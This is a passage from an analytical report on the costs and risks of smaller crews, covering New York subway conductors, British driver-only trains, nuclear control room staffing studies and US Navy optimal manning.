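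Removing all the conductors would leave about 4,900 operators, judging by Armlovich's figures. Raising each operator's yearly pay by $10,000 would cost $49 million, about a ninth of the saving, so the union could in theory negotiate raises of about $90,000 a year per operator before the MTA was worse off.

### The conductor's other work

The Transport Workers Union (TWU), which represents the conductors, argues in *New Push for NY Legislation Requiring Two-Person Crews on Subway Trains* (2026) that besides working the doors, they deter crime, call the police and help with evacuations. Dustin Jones, who uses a wheelchair, has ridden only in the conductor's car for 15 years because he can knock on the window if something goes wrong. Rasheta Bunting, who is blind, has been through three evacuations between stations, after a blackout, a derailment and the death of someone riding on the roof of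 a train.

The union's poll found that 87 percent of riders supported a law requiring conductors and 86 percent believed that conductors deter crime. A polling firm interviewed 1,517 people in February 2026, with a margin of error of about 2.5 points, but 48 percent of the sample came from New Jersey and Long Island, outside the city. Only 61 percent opposed moving to one-person crews, so at least a quarter of respondents supported the law without opposing the change it was meant to prevent. This suggests that the wording of the questions mattered.

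The published results also did not include what riders would pay for a conductor. The subway provides more than a billion rides a year, so $442 million is less than 44 cents a ride. If the average rider values the conductor's presence at more than that, removing conductors costs society more than it saves, even if nobody is hurt. Some riders, like Jones, probably value it at much more, but many never speak to a conductor.

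Opponents of the law say that conductors do not make trains measurably safer. Manhattan Institute's *The $442 Million Question*, an opinion article, says that a two-person crew did not prevent a passenger's death in 2022, when a Q train caught his clothing in its doors and dragged him. It adds that in a similar incident in London in 2018, the brakes engaged automatically and the passenger survived. One death on a two-person train shows only that a conductor can miss something. New York's own one-person trains would be better evidence because they have run since 1996, but they are mostly shuttles and off-peak trains, so they provide little information about full trains at rush hour.

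The same article suggests spending the money on platform doors, which also protect people whom no conductor could reach in time. After Seoul installed them, yearly subway deaths fell from 70 in 2003 to two in 2010. A city that removed conductors and spent part of the savings on platform doors could end up with fewer deaths, but nothing obliges the MTA to do this.

### Two bills and a contract

MTA managers considered one-person trains as early as 1962. In 2005 they ran the L line that way for several months, until an arbitrator ruled that the MTA had not properly bargained for the change. In 2012 they asked for one-person trains on the L and 7 lines and then withdrew the request.

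In June 2025 the New York State Legislature passed a bill requiring a conductor on any subway train with more than two cars. The vote was 144 to 0 in the Assembly and 57 to 2 in the Senate, according to Lassen (2025), in *New York governor vetoes bill requiring two-person subway crews*. Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed the bill on December 19. It would have ended existing one-person service, which would have cost up to $10 million a year, and Hochul said in her veto message that it would also limit the benefit of new trains and signals. She called one-person operation safe, according to Streetsblog's *Hochul Vetoed Controversial Bill Mandating Two Operators on Most Subway Trains*.

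Supporters rewrote the bill to answer the $10 million objection. The 2026 version exempts trains that may already run with one person, according to the New York State Senate's summary. It would therefore add little to current spending, but it would still rule out the much larger saving from converting the other lines. *Subway staffing* (Stark-Miller, 2026) reported that both chambers passed the bill in the first week of June 2026 and that it needed Hochul's signature to become law. At the start of November, *MTA should eliminate some jobs to prepare for budget woes, watchdog writes* (Nessen, 2026) still described one-person trains as a future possibility.

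After the veto, John Chiarello, president of the union's Local 100, said the contract already prevented the MTA from expanding one-person trains without the union's consent. That contract was due to expire in May 2026, but New York's Taylor Law keeps the terms of an expired public contract in force until the two sides agree on a new one. In return, the law forbids public employees to strike. The MTA therefore has to offer the union something in exchange for its consent, and the union has no deadline to agree.

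In the autumn of 2026 the MTA and Local 100 disagreed over health contributions and absence rules, not crew size. The MTA had asked workers to pay 12 percent toward health care instead of 2 percent and wanted stricter rules on absence, according to The Chief's *TWU leader threatens to block transit worker contract over concessions* (2026). A tentative two-year deal included raises of 4 and 4.5 percent and left health contributions unchanged. The local's executive committee rejected it on November 20, mainly over penalties for chronic absence, as The Chief's *Local 100 contract agreement with MTA rejected by union's executive committee* (2026) reported. Chiarello took the deal to the larger executive board anyway, though it was unlikely to pass. Two union sources expected any new talks to wait until 2027, and conductors remain on the trains in the meantime.

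### Door accidents and driver workload in Britain

British main-line railways have run trains both with and without guards for decades. Driver-only trains began running between Bedford and London in 1983, after a dispute that had left new electric trains idle. By the mid-2010s, drivers controlled the doors on roughly a third of Britain's passenger services. A government-commissioned review by Roy McNulty had recommended in 2011 that this become the norm.

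The Rail Safety and Standards Board, an industry body, studied decades of accident data and concluded that dispatching a train without a guard added no risk. In January 2017 the rail regulator accepted driver-operated doors on Southern, a commuter railway south of London, provided that the equipment, procedures and training were adequate. Comparisons of trains with and without guards may be biased, because the railways first converted busy suburban lines, which have better lighting, more cameras and more platform staff than rural ones. Those lines are also more crowded, which creates more chances for an accident, so the bias could go either way.

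Two accidents show how each arrangement can fail. At James Street station in Liverpool in 2011, a guard signaled a train to leave while a 16-year-old girl was leaning against it. She fell and died, and a court convicted the guard of manslaughter. At Hayes and Harlington, west of London, in 2015, a driver-only train dragged a woman whose hand was caught in the doors. Investigators concluded that the driver had skipped or rushed the final check, and may have trusted the light that shows the doors are closed. This resembles the over-trust that Skitka found in the flying experiments.

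Drivers' unions object to the workload of the door check. If a 12-car train has two cameras per car, the driver has 24 small pictures to examine. At half a second each, this takes 12 seconds, by which time the platform in the first picture may have changed. The driver has to choose between hurrying, which misses more, and taking care, which delays the train at every stop. After an accident or a breakdown, a lone driver also has to call the signaler, protect the train and calm the passengers, tasks that a guard would share. These burdens on the remaining worker, B in the net-saving formula, do not appear in accident statistics unless something goes wrong.

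### Fares and wheelchair ramps

Subway passengers usually pay at a gate, but on many British and American commuter trains the second crew member sells or checks tickets. Suppose a guard costs £40 for an hour-long trip. If 300 passengers each owe £8, the fares total £2,400, and the saving from removing the guard disappears if fare dodging rises by 1.7 percentage points. With 30 passengers the fares total £240, and dodging would have to rise by 17 points. A rise that large can happen on a rural line where the guard is the only person selling tickets, but station gates can prevent most of the increase on a busy line. An unpaid fare is mostly a transfer from the railway to the passenger, so the employer loses more from it than society does.

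On New York's commuter railroads, Armlovich proposed halving the number of conductors and checking tickets at random. He would have kept one conductor on every train, partly to help passengers at stations with low platforms. His plan would have saved $292 million a year by removing 1,272 posts. That is about $230,000 a post, much more than on the subway, so fare dodging would have to rise substantially to cancel the saving. In a 2026 report, the Citizens Budget Commission estimated that removing more than 1,000 such posts would save $380 million a year.

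A wheelchair user who needs a ramp cannot board a train if nobody is there to put it down. Subway platforms are often level with the train floor, but many British railway platforms are not. Station staff can put down the ramp instead of a guard, but whether that is cheaper depends on the number of stations. On a line with 20 unstaffed stations and six trains in service at a time, each hour of service would require six hours of work from guards or 20 from station staff. The railway could instead send mobile staff to meet passengers who book ahead, but those passengers could then no longer turn up and travel without booking, as everyone else can.

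### What the British strikes cost

In 2016 Southern's operator decided that drivers would close the doors and that guards would become "on-board supervisors". Supervisors would still work on the trains, but a train could leave without one, for example if the supervisor was ill. Guards began striking that April. When the drivers' union ASLEF joined the strikes in December, Southern ran no trains on strike days. ASLEF settled in November 2017 for a pay rise of 28.5 percent over five years.

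Researchers at the University of Chichester estimated the damage to the British economy at about £300 million, a rough figure because some commuters worked from home or made up the time later. Southern had about 400 guards. Assuming each cost £45,000 a year, removing all of them would have saved £18 million a year, and it would have taken nearly 17 years to save £300 million. The drivers' raise reduces the saving. If ordinary pay awards would have given them 15 percent over the same period, the raise gave them an extra 13.5 percent. For 1,000 drivers on £50,000, that costs about £7 million a year, which cuts the saving to about £11 million a year and extends the 17 years to about 27.

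Society and the railway would share those costs unequally, and the railway's owner might have counted only a few years' worth. Southern kept the guards' posts, so it saved no wages to offset the cost of the strikes, but it could now run trains that it would otherwise have cancelled. South Western Railway, which serves the area southwest of London, had a similar dispute. It promised to keep a guard on its trains but wanted drivers to be able to work the doors, and guards struck for 27 days around December 2019.

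A strike is a one-time cost, so it matters less the longer the new arrangement lasts and the more posts it removes. New York's full saving is so large that it could cover the cost of even a damaging dispute within a few years. New lines can avoid such disputes because nobody already works on them. Washington, San Francisco and Atlanta began with one-person trains, and 73 percent of the new rapid transit lines with no road crossings in 2025 were automated, according to Effective Transit Alliance's *No Need to Wait*.

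### Keeping the person and changing the job

Many disputes described as the removal of a guard are really about who closes the doors. The arrangements have different effects on cost.

| Arrangement | Who closes the doors | Pay saved | Help on board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional guard | Guard | None | On every train |
| On-board supervisor | Driver | None at first | On most trains |
| Driver alone | Driver | The guard's pay | From the driver, by intercom |
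| Automated train with attendant | Attendant | The driver's pay | On every train |

The on-board supervisor can spend the whole trip with passengers, which may improve service, and the railway can still run the train if the supervisor is absent. Unions fear that the post will be easy to abolish later if trains can run without it. ScotRail, the main passenger operator in Scotland, settled a dispute in 2016 by having drivers open the doors and guards close them. This makes each stop slightly faster because passengers don't have to wait for the guard to reach a control panel. A train still cannot leave without its guard.

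On New York's most automated lines, the train operator may now be easier to remove than the conductor. Computers drive the L and 7 trains, and the operator's remaining duties include pressing a button every 20 seconds to show alertness, according to Nessen. The Citizens Budget Commission's latest report therefore proposes removing the operators on these two lines and keeping the conductors. London's Docklands Light Railway has worked this way since 1987, with an attendant who closes the doors, checks tickets and can drive if the computer fails. The attendant's driving skill would fade without practice, as Bainbridge warned, but this arrangement keeps the person whom passengers can find and ask for help.

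## Nuclear control rooms with fewer operators

Nuclear control rooms usually have three or more people on duty, but they are relevant here because researchers have directly tested what happens when a crew shrinks as its plant becomes easier to run. The smallest crew tested had two people, one of whom was also the supervisor. Stopping a train is the safe response to most trouble, but a reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown, so the crew still has to keep it cool.

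### The crew and the legal minimum

In the most common type of plant, high-pressure water carries heat from the reactor to steam generators, where it boils a separate supply of water to drive the turbine. The reactor operator looks after the reactor and its water circuit, while the balance-of-plant operator looks after the turbine, the water supply to the steam generators and the rest. A supervisor directs both, and some crews have a fourth licensed member who monitors the main safety indicators and helps where needed.

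In normal operation, the crew monitors the plant, adjusts its output and sends field operators to check equipment. In an emergency, the two operators follow written procedures, each for their own half of the plant. The supervisor sets priorities and keeps track of the whole plant, and someone has to call firefighters, managers and the authorities. Once the immediate danger has passed, the crew cools the plant down while keeping temperatures, pressures and water levels within range.

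The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, sets the minimum crew in 10 CFR 50.54(m). The rule distinguishes operators, who may handle the controls, from senior operators, who may also direct others. The table gives the minimum for each shift when every reactor on the site is running, according to the NRC's *Technical Basis for Regulatory Guidance for Assessing Exemption Requests* (2004).

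| Reactors on the site | Control rooms | Senior operators | Operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | One | 2 | 2 |
| Two | One | 2 | 3 |
| Two | Two | 3 | 4 |
| Three | Three | 4 | 6 |

According to the same report, the numbers reflect a policy of having enough people to run the plant safely, "plus one more, in case something happens to one of them". The fourth person at a one-reactor plant is therefore partly a backup. Under NRC guidance, plants should also have enough licensed staff for five rotating shifts, so a one-reactor plant needs at least 20. The table covers only plants with up to three reactors and no more than two per control room, which later became a problem for companies that wanted to run many small reactors together.

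### Eight crews from Loviisa

In the 1990s, several manufacturers were designing plants with passive safety systems, which rely on gravity and natural circulation instead of pumps. These systems give operators more time to act and fewer things to do. The engineering company ABB expected one operator to be enough for its design during normal operation and never planned for more than two. Westinghouse and General Electric intended to keep the crews that the rule required. No manufacturer had tested crews on its design.

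Hallbert, Sebok and Morisseau (2000), in *A Study of Control Room Staffing Levels for Advanced Reactors*, first checked how much the emergency work would change. They compared 32 sets of emergency instructions for the Westinghouse and General Electric designs with those for existing plants. On average, only about four activities in each set differed. Operators would therefore do much the same job in an emergency, though with more time and better displays.

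The researchers then recruited eight crews from the Loviisa nuclear plant in Finland. Four crews worked in the plant's training simulator, which represented a conventional plant. The other four worked at a research laboratory in Halden, Norway, in a compact control room with computer screens, a shared overview display and more automation. Both simulators used a model of the Loviisa plant, but the researchers changed the physics so that, for example, steam generators that lost their water supply took about twice as long to boil dry in the Halden simulator.

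In each setting, two crews had four members, in line with the American rule, and two had the minimum. The minimum was three people in the conventional plant and two in the advanced plant, where the supervisor also did one of the operators' jobs.

Every crew faced the same five accidents in random order, each lasting between one hour and two and a half:

- a broken tube in a steam generator, with a fire in the turbine hall and a safety valve stuck open;
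- a complete loss of the water supply to the steam generators;
- a loss of outside electricity, with a safety valve stuck open;
- a leak of reactor water outside the containment building, which also disabled instruments;
- a steam generator that overfilled.

The first three had clear symptoms and familiar procedures. The last two were harder to diagnose because symptoms were misleading or events moved too fast.

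Several times during each accident, the researchers froze the simulator for five to seven minutes. The operators rated their workload on NASA's Task Load Index and answered 18 questions about whether pressures, temperatures and levels had risen or fallen and what they would do next. The answers measured situation awareness, or how well the operators understood what the plant was doing. Two observers rated teamwork. Afterward, three experts rated the crew's overall performance, and a licensed supervisor used logs and recordings to score how well the crew had completed the necessary tasks.

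### What crew size changed

All the crews had trouble when something failed. Their workload roughly doubled, and their situation awareness fell by about a fifth and never fully recovered.

Small and normal-sized crews did equally well on the critical tasks, such as isolating a broken steam generator, but the small crews did worse at stabilizing and cooling the plant afterward. Hallbert and colleagues suggest that the small crews dropped work that seemed less urgent, or that an hour or more of high workload wore them down. Most of the extra workload fell on the supervisor, who had fewer people to delegate to. This extra workload is B in the net-saving formula, the burden on whoever remains.

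Crews in the advanced plant did better than crews in the conventional plant on critical tasks and on cooling down the plant, and their teamwork was better and steadier. They also reported a higher workload, which they blamed on unfamiliar automation that they had only two and a half days to learn. Nobody knows whether the difference in workload would have disappeared with practice.

In the most quoted result, removing people worsened crew performance on several measures in the conventional plant but did not seem to in the advanced one.

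| Measure | Conventional plant: three people instead of four | Advanced plant: two people instead of four |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' rating of performance | Much lower | Slightly higher, but not significantly |
| Situation awareness | Lower | Higher |
| Teamwork | Lower | About the same |
| Average workload | Higher before and just after the failure | No significant difference |

Hallbert and colleagues conclude that the right crew depends on the design of the control room. The large conventional room needed people in several places at once, while the compact one suited a few people sitting close together around one display. The four-person crews in the advanced plant had the worst drop in awareness. When their awareness was lowest, they judged the plant's condition only slightly better than chance.

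The average workload in the table doesn't show that the two supervisors who were also operators reported a much higher workload than anyone else in the study. Both said they worried about losing their overview of the plant while working the controls, and about having to talk to the authorities at the same time. They were also uneasy about being alone in the control room whenever their colleague went to check something in the plant.

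### How far eight crews can carry the conclusion

Comparing the two plants or the two crew sizes puts four crews on each side, so a clear difference is moderately good evidence. If crew size made no difference, the four larger crews would all outrank the four smaller ones only one time in 70. But each combination of crew size and plant type had only two crews, so even if crew size made no difference in the advanced plant, both two-person crews would outrank both four-person crews one time in six.

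The published statistics make the evidence look stronger than it is. The significance test for the experts' ratings uses about 120 ratings, but they all came from the same eight crews. The researchers also discussed results as weak as the 20 percent level, where a test will find an effect one time in five even if none exists. They did this because they thought missing a real danger was as bad as reporting a false one. That is sensible for a safety study, but it makes individual findings less certain.

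The advanced plant also had different screens, more automation, a smaller room and slower accidents, so it is unclear which of these helped. Its minimum crew was smaller too. The scores for completed tasks showed no sign that the effect of crew size depended on the type of plant. The evidence that two people suit an advanced plant therefore comes from ratings and questionnaires, while the evidence that small crews did worse at cooldown comes from the task scores.

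The data are also old. *Effects of advanced plant design features and control room staffing* (1997) appears to describe the same experiment, so the crews used screens and software from the mid-1990s or earlier. Accidents of this length could not show how well two people stay alert through a quiet night shift, the weakness Bainbridge described.

### Six reactors and two or three operators

Small modular reactors, which produce up to about 300 megawatts each, make staffing harder. Many plant designs run several reactors from one control room, so a smaller crew per reactor means each operator has more reactors to watch.

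In a 2010 experiment at Halden, three-person crews ran either one simulated reactor or two. They completed their tasks better with one reactor but had better situation awareness with two. Arigi and Eitrheim (2024), in *Staffing in Small Modular Reactors*, suggest that the crews running two reactors may have given up some task work to keep an overview. Some operators said the second reactor was more than they could handle, even with a colleague's help.

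Arigi and Eitrheim then tested crews on a simulator of six small reactors in 2022 and 2023. Twenty licensed operators from American and Swedish plants worked in four crews of two and four crews of three. None had run more than one reactor at a time in this way before, and the researchers let them organize the work as they liked. After ten quiet minutes of monitoring, each crew faced scenarios of 15 to 20 minutes with planned tasks and failures at several reactors.

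Two-person crews mostly split the control room, with three reactors each. At first, one operator read out a step and the other carried it out, so each action was cross-checked. As the scenarios became more complex, they gave up checking every action. Three-person crews took two reactors each for control work. Typically one person acted, another checked, and the third watched all six reactors. They mostly kept this up as the work became harder, though monitoring suffered when the third person had to help with a check.

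Crews noticed trouble much sooner with a third person. When one reactor's power began to rise abnormally, all four three-person crews saw it on the overview display within seconds. The two-person crews missed it for at least a few minutes, and they generally relied more on alarms to detect problems.

When several reactors failed at once, two-person and three-person crews were both uncomfortable and tried to deal with one problem at a time. Two-person crews paused what they were doing to attend to the new problem, with no cross-check and nobody watching the other reactors. Three-person crews could choose, and they sometimes delayed a task to keep the cross-check and sometimes skipped it to avoid the delay. Crews of both sizes talked less as the work piled up, and some operators wrongly assumed that a colleague was handling something.

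Yet the two groups rated their workload about the same. Arigi and Eitrheim suggest that the smaller crews kept their workload manageable by dropping checks and monitoring. If so, workload ratings are a poor way to decide how many operators a plant needs. An employer could remove the third operator, find that the other two felt no busier, and not notice that R, the expected cost of errors, had risen.

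Training, as well as crew size, may have affected detection speed. The two-person crews went first, and the first two crews in the study learned the system in a classroom, while later crews practiced on the simulator. All the operators also faced the scenarios in order of increasing difficulty, so they were learning as they went. Still, a crew of three can leave one person free to watch while the other two are busy.

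### How a plant gets permission for a smaller crew

American plants licensed under the older rules can ask the NRC for an exemption from the fixed minimum crew size. They must show that the smaller crew would protect the public about as well as the required one. EASA applies a similar test to smaller flight crews, as does the FRA to one-person trains.

The 2004 NRC report describes how reviewers should judge such a request. The applicant first explains how the plant will run and which tasks people and machines will perform. It then selects the situations most likely to overwhelm the crew and does a task analysis, which breaks the work into steps and asks who must do each one, how fast and with what information. It draws up a staffing plan from this analysis. Finally, it validates the plan by showing that the crew can cope. This can involve talking through events at a table, modeling the crew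 on a computer or, most directly, testing real crews in a simulator.

Applicants can choose the events they test, so reviewers check that the tests include the hardest ones. The Halden results suggest that validation should continue through the long cooldown after the emergency, where small crews did worse, and should measure missed signals and skipped checks as well as workload.

NuScale, an American reactor company, went furthest with this approach. *Human Performance in Operation of Small Modular Reactors* (Blackett, Eitrheim and colleagues, 2022) describes NuScale's proposal to run up to 12 reactors from one control room. NuScale tested crews in a simulator, and the NRC at first approved a minimum of six licensed operators per shift for all 12 reactors. In 2021 the NRC accepted three. The standard rule requires four for a single conventional reactor.

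Passive systems make the low staffing in these designs less alarming, because they can keep a reactor safe without anyone acting. Canadian plants already run up to four large reactors from one control room. But three operators for 12 reactors is half as many people per reactor as the larger Halden crews had, and those crews had to choose between skipping cross-checks and accepting delays when several reactors failed together.

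New plants no longer need an exemption. In 2026 the NRC introduced Part 53, a set of rules for licensing new reactors, which took effect on April 29 (Hogan Lovells, *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*). Applicants can still use the older licensing routes instead (Morgan Lewis, *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors*, 2026).

Part 53 has no table of crew sizes. Its staffing section, in eCFR's *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations*, requires applicants to propose their own numbers and justify them with studies of how people will do the work. Once the NRC approves the staffing plan, the plant must keep that many people until it has closed for good and removed its fuel, unless it changes the plan through a set procedure. Under NRC guidance, reviewers judge these plans by the new standard, not as exemptions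 from the old one.

A further category covers plants that stay safe without any human action. Under eCFR's *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities*, these plants must handle accidents with features that plausible human errors cannot disable and that need no manual backup. They need enough operators to monitor the reactors continuously and to keep someone responsible at all times. The rule does not specify a number, so an applicant could propose one person for several reactors. Operators must still be trained and pass examinations, but they don't need individual licenses. eCFR's *Generally licensed reactor operators* grants a general license to anyone whose job may involve the controls.

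Existing plants may also see changes, because in September 2026 the NRC proposed a broad overhaul of its rules for current and future reactors (Hale (2026), *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*). It had not completed the overhaul by October 22, when it described a narrower rule on test data as its first major reactor change under the same presidential order (*NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing Using DOE and DOW Reactor Test* (2026)).

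### Operator pay per megawatt-hour

The savings explain why small-reactor companies care so much about crew size. Blackett and colleagues call reduced staffing one of the main economic drivers of small reactors. A control room needs roughly the same crew whether its reactor is large or small, but a small reactor has far less electricity to sell. If each shift has n licensed operators and the plant needs five shifts, then

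operator pay per megawatt-hour = 5 × n × w / (8,760 × P × f),

where w is the yearly pay cost of one operator, 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, P is the plant's power in megawatts, and f is the share of its full output that it achieves over the year.

The table uses the crew of four that the standard rule requires and the five shifts in the NRC's guidance. The small reactor produces 45 megawatts, like the one modeled in Halden's first small-reactor simulator. The other figures are invented round numbers: each operator costs $200,000 a year, the large reactor produces 1,000 megawatts, and every plant averages 90 percent of its full output.

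| Plant | Operators per shift | Yearly pay | Pay per megawatt-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large reactor | 4 | $4 million | $0.51 |
| One small reactor | 4 | $4 million | $11.27 |
| One small reactor | 2 | $2 million | $5.64 |
| Six small reactors, one control room | 3 | $3 million | $1.41 |
| Six small reactors, one control room | 2 | $2 million | $0.94 |
| Twelve small reactors, one control room | 3 | $3 million | $0.70 |

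At a wholesale price of $50 per megawatt-hour, also an invented figure, the four operators cost the large plant 1 percent of its revenue and the single small reactor 23 percent. Changing w would change every row in proportion, so the small reactor's operators would still cost about 22 times as much per megawatt-hour as the large plant's. The owner of a single small reactor has a strong reason to halve the crew. Putting 12 reactors in one room saves far more per megawatt-hour than halving the crew does, and leaves little to gain from cutting the crew further.

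A large plant has much less reason to take the risk. Halving its crew would save $2 million a year, but the reactor earns $1.2 million a day at full power, so the saving would be gone if the smaller crew caused two more days of shutdown a year. The single small reactor earns $54,000 a day, so the same saving would cover 37 lost days. An existing plant would also have to rebuild a control room designed for more people, since smaller crews did worse in the conventional setting at Loviisa. If the rebuilding and simulator trials cost $50 million, the savings would take 25 years to cover them.

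By the same calculation, the third operator's post in the six-reactor experiment costs $1 million a year across five shifts, or 47 cents per megawatt-hour. It pays for itself if it prevents about three days of shutdown per reactor each year. The Halden crews give some reason to think that a third person catches faults earlier, but nobody has measured how many shutdowns that would prevent.

Serious accidents are harder to include. If one cost $100 billion, a rise in yearly accident risk of 1 in 50,000 would cancel the $2 million saving at a large plant. A small reactor holds less radioactive material, and if its worst accident cost a tenth as much, the break-even rise would be 1 in 5,000. At a plant that needs no human action to stay safe, removing an operator would add almost nothing to this risk, and the owner could decide mainly by comparing pay with lost output. The decision then depends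 on whether the designers are right that the plant needs no human action, which the NRC has to judge before the plant has any operating record.

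## US Navy ships with smaller crews

When the US Navy cut its warship crews, government auditors compared the pay it saved with what the ships later cost to run. Few studies of two-person teams make that comparison, so the case is relevant even though the crews number in the tens or hundreds and the cuts left no one working alone.

The Navy started cutting the crews of its surface ships in 2001, under a policy called optimal manning, and began restoring them in 2010. Its budget had fallen by 40 percent since 1985, while the cost of operating and supporting the fleet had barely changed, according to the Office of Naval Research's *Optimizing Surface Ship Manning*. Unless that cost fell, the Navy would have too little money to replace old ships.

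### How the Navy decided that it needed fewer sailors

*Impact of Manning and Infrastructure Initiatives on the Surface Navy* (Rodney, Bowes and colleagues, 2009) describes the main trial, which ran on the destroyer USS Milius from June 2001 to October 2002. The Navy asked the crew how to streamline watches, maintenance, training and office work, and most of their suggestions were cheap changes to rules or equipment. The ship performed satisfactorily with 235 enlisted sailors, compared with about 300 on destroyers of its type. By 2006 the Navy had extended the approach to cruisers, frigates and amphibious ships, which carry marines. But the 16-month trial was probably too short for neglected upkeep to show up as rust and breakdowns.

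The Navy eliminated some of the work that larger crews had done and moved some of it ashore. In ordinary conditions at sea, it stopped posting lookouts on the left and right sides of the ship and merged several watch positions into one, according to *Military Readiness* (2010), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress. The Navy also planned to remove 2,313 pay and personnel clerks from 165 ships and hire 1,517 civilians on land, about two for every three clerks removed. Smaller crews needed more maintenance help from workshops ashore, but the Navy was shrinking those workshops at the same time, which pushed some of their work back onto the crews.

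The Navy also changed the assumptions in the computer model that converts each ship's workload into a number of sailors. In February 2002 it raised the standard working week at sea from 67 to 70 hours. It cut the extra time allowed for getting out and putting away tools from 30 to 15 percent, and a general productivity allowance from 20 percent to between 2 and 8 percent. If the two allowances multiply, 100 hours of hands-on repair went from counting as 156 hours of work to counting as 117 to 124. The model would then assign about a quarter fewer sailors to the same repairs.

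Officials told GAO that they changed these standards to reduce the calculated requirement to the number of posts the Navy already funded. They also cited a study suggesting that the working week could be longer, but it covered only one ship, and the researchers had warned against applying its findings to other ships.

Between 2001 and 2009, the required enlisted crew fell from 383 to 301 on the average cruiser and from 324 to 259 on the average destroyer. The number of enlisted sailors assigned fell less, from 342 to 291 on cruisers and from 290 to 240 on destroyers, because the ships had never had the full number required.

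The strategy behind optimal manning called for these smaller crews to be complete and properly trained at all times, but Rodney and colleagues found that crews held only 65 to 70 percent of the specialist qualifications their ships required. The cuts had not changed that percentage, but a smaller crew has fewer people who can cover for a missing specialist.

### Pay saved and maintenance added

GAO's *Navy Force Structure* (2017) examined crew sizes and costs from fiscal years 2000 to 2015. It found that total operating and support costs, which include pay and maintenance, rose during the optimal manning period of 2003 to 2012 and kept rising for most ship classes afterward. The maintenance backlog also rose.

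*Navy Readiness* (Pendleton 2017), Senate testimony by the director who led the audit, gives the figures by type of ship. The table shows the average change in yearly cost per ship between the start of optimal manning and 2015, in millions of 2015 dollars. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the share of the maintenance increase that would cancel the recorded saving in pay if smaller crews caused it.

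| Type of ship | Personnel | Maintenance | Share that cancels the saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruisers | −0.7 | +12.7 | 6% |
| Destroyers | −0.6 | +9.3 | 6% |
| Amphibious assault ships | −10.8 | +14.7 | 73% |
| Dock landing ships | +0.8 | +8.8 | No saving |
| Aircraft carriers | −14.6 | +41.0 | 36% |

The 6 percent figures probably make the policy look worse than it was. By 2015 the Navy had restored some of the posts, and higher pay for the remaining sailors may have hidden part of the saving. If each of the 50 enlisted sailors missing from a destroyer in 2009 would have cost $100,000 a year, an invented figure, the Navy saved $5 million a year on that ship. To cancel that saving, smaller crews would have to account for 54 percent of the increase in a destroyer's maintenance costs.

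Navy officials attributed the cost increase to smaller crews, longer deployments and other factors. The auditors did not separate these causes, so the audit does not establish what percentage of the increase came from smaller crews. Four months later, Pendleton told the Senate that ships had deteriorated with fewer sailors to maintain them, and that this had contributed to cost increases that outweighed any savings. The audit's method cannot support that strong a claim about cause.

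Heavier use is a serious rival explanation for the rise in maintenance costs. The fleet shrank from 333 ships in 1998 to 277 in 2017, but the Navy kept about 100 of them deployed throughout, so each ship spent more time away. Age is another, since the Navy's newest cruiser entered service in 1994 and every cruiser was therefore 12 years older in 2015 than in 2003. Maintenance costs also kept rising after the Navy began to restore crews, although lasting damage from earlier neglect could explain that.

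Comparing types of ship also suggests that crew size was not the only cause of rising maintenance costs. Between 2002 and 2009, dock landing ships lost only about 20 enlisted sailors each, according to Rodney and colleagues, while destroyers lost 62 to 75. Yet maintenance costs rose by almost the same amount on both. This is weak evidence because the ships differ in many other ways, but it does not support the idea that bigger crew cuts led to bigger cost increases.

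### How postponed upkeep becomes expensive

The case against the crew cuts rests more on what happened aboard the ships. Rodney and colleagues found that the maintenance backlog had grown mostly in low-priority jobs that the crew does itself. A tired crew can safely postpone such a job once, but not week after week. Suppose that scraping and painting a rusty patch costs $300 in a sailor's time, and that replacing the steel later costs $20,000. Skipping the job saves money only if fewer than 1.5 percent of the skipped patches need new steel.

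Ships also reported more broken equipment, and the increase closely followed the fall in crew numbers on cruisers, destroyers and frigates. But the Navy had cut training and shore workshops over the same years, so Rodney and colleagues could not isolate the effect of crew size.

Those other cuts made it harder for a small crew to keep up. In 2003 the Navy replaced a six-month course for new officers with computer discs to study on board, saving about $50 million a year. Leaders on 11 ships told GAO that people trained by computer needed more teaching when they arrived, and that smaller crews had fewer people to teach them. Senior sailors did work that juniors had once done alone. In a Navy test, engineering students on the new curriculum remembered more than those on the old one, but nobody tested them again after they joined their ships. The smaller workshops also gave mechanics fewer chances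 to practice between tours at sea.

Before the cuts, cruisers and destroyers typically prepared for their major inspections with their own crews, but afterward they needed sailors from other ships and from shore. This may have hidden the damage, because a ship that passes with help appears to be in the same condition as one that passes without it. The units that lend the sailors lose their labor.

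In 2009 two admirals asked a panel led by retired Vice Admiral Phillip Balisle to find out why the surface fleet was deteriorating. One of the admirals, John Harvey, published the outcome on his command's blog in *Surface Force Readiness* (JCHjr, 2010). The panel confirmed their suspicion that smaller crews, less training and reduced maintenance had together begun to degrade the fleet and would shorten its ships' lives.

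*Lean Manning goes Salamander*, by the naval blogger CDR Salamander (2010), reproduces a Navy Times article that gives some of the panel's figures. The share of ships failing inspection rose from about 3.5 percent between 1994 and 1999 to almost 14 percent between 2005 and 2009. Technical problems with the main radar on cruisers and destroyers had increased by 45 percent since 2004. GAO, which looked only at cruisers and destroyers from 2003 on, considered the inspections too few to show a trend.

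The panel also warned that destroyers were on course to last 25 to 27 years instead of the planned 30. If a destroyer costs $1.8 billion, an invented round figure, each year of a 30-year life costs $60 million. The yearly cost rises to $67 million if the ship lasts 27 years and $72 million if it lasts 25. The extra $7 million to $12 million a year is more than the $5 million saved on 50 sailors. The loss comes decades later, which reduces its present value, and crew size was only one cause of the shorter service lives. But the loss doesn't appear in the budget for the year the Navy cuts the posts.

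### The Littoral Combat Ship

The Navy cut crew size furthest on the Littoral Combat Ship, a small, fast warship for coastal waters. It designed the ship for a core crew of 40, plus sailors to operate its aircraft and interchangeable weapons packages, for a total of 78. At a 2010 hearing, published in the House Armed Services Committee's *Fleet Readiness* (2010), admirals explained that with so few sailors aboard, contractors had to do the basic preventive maintenance that crews did on other ships, and clean and paint the ship in port. Staff ashore also ordered its parts, and engineers ashore checked its engine data every day.

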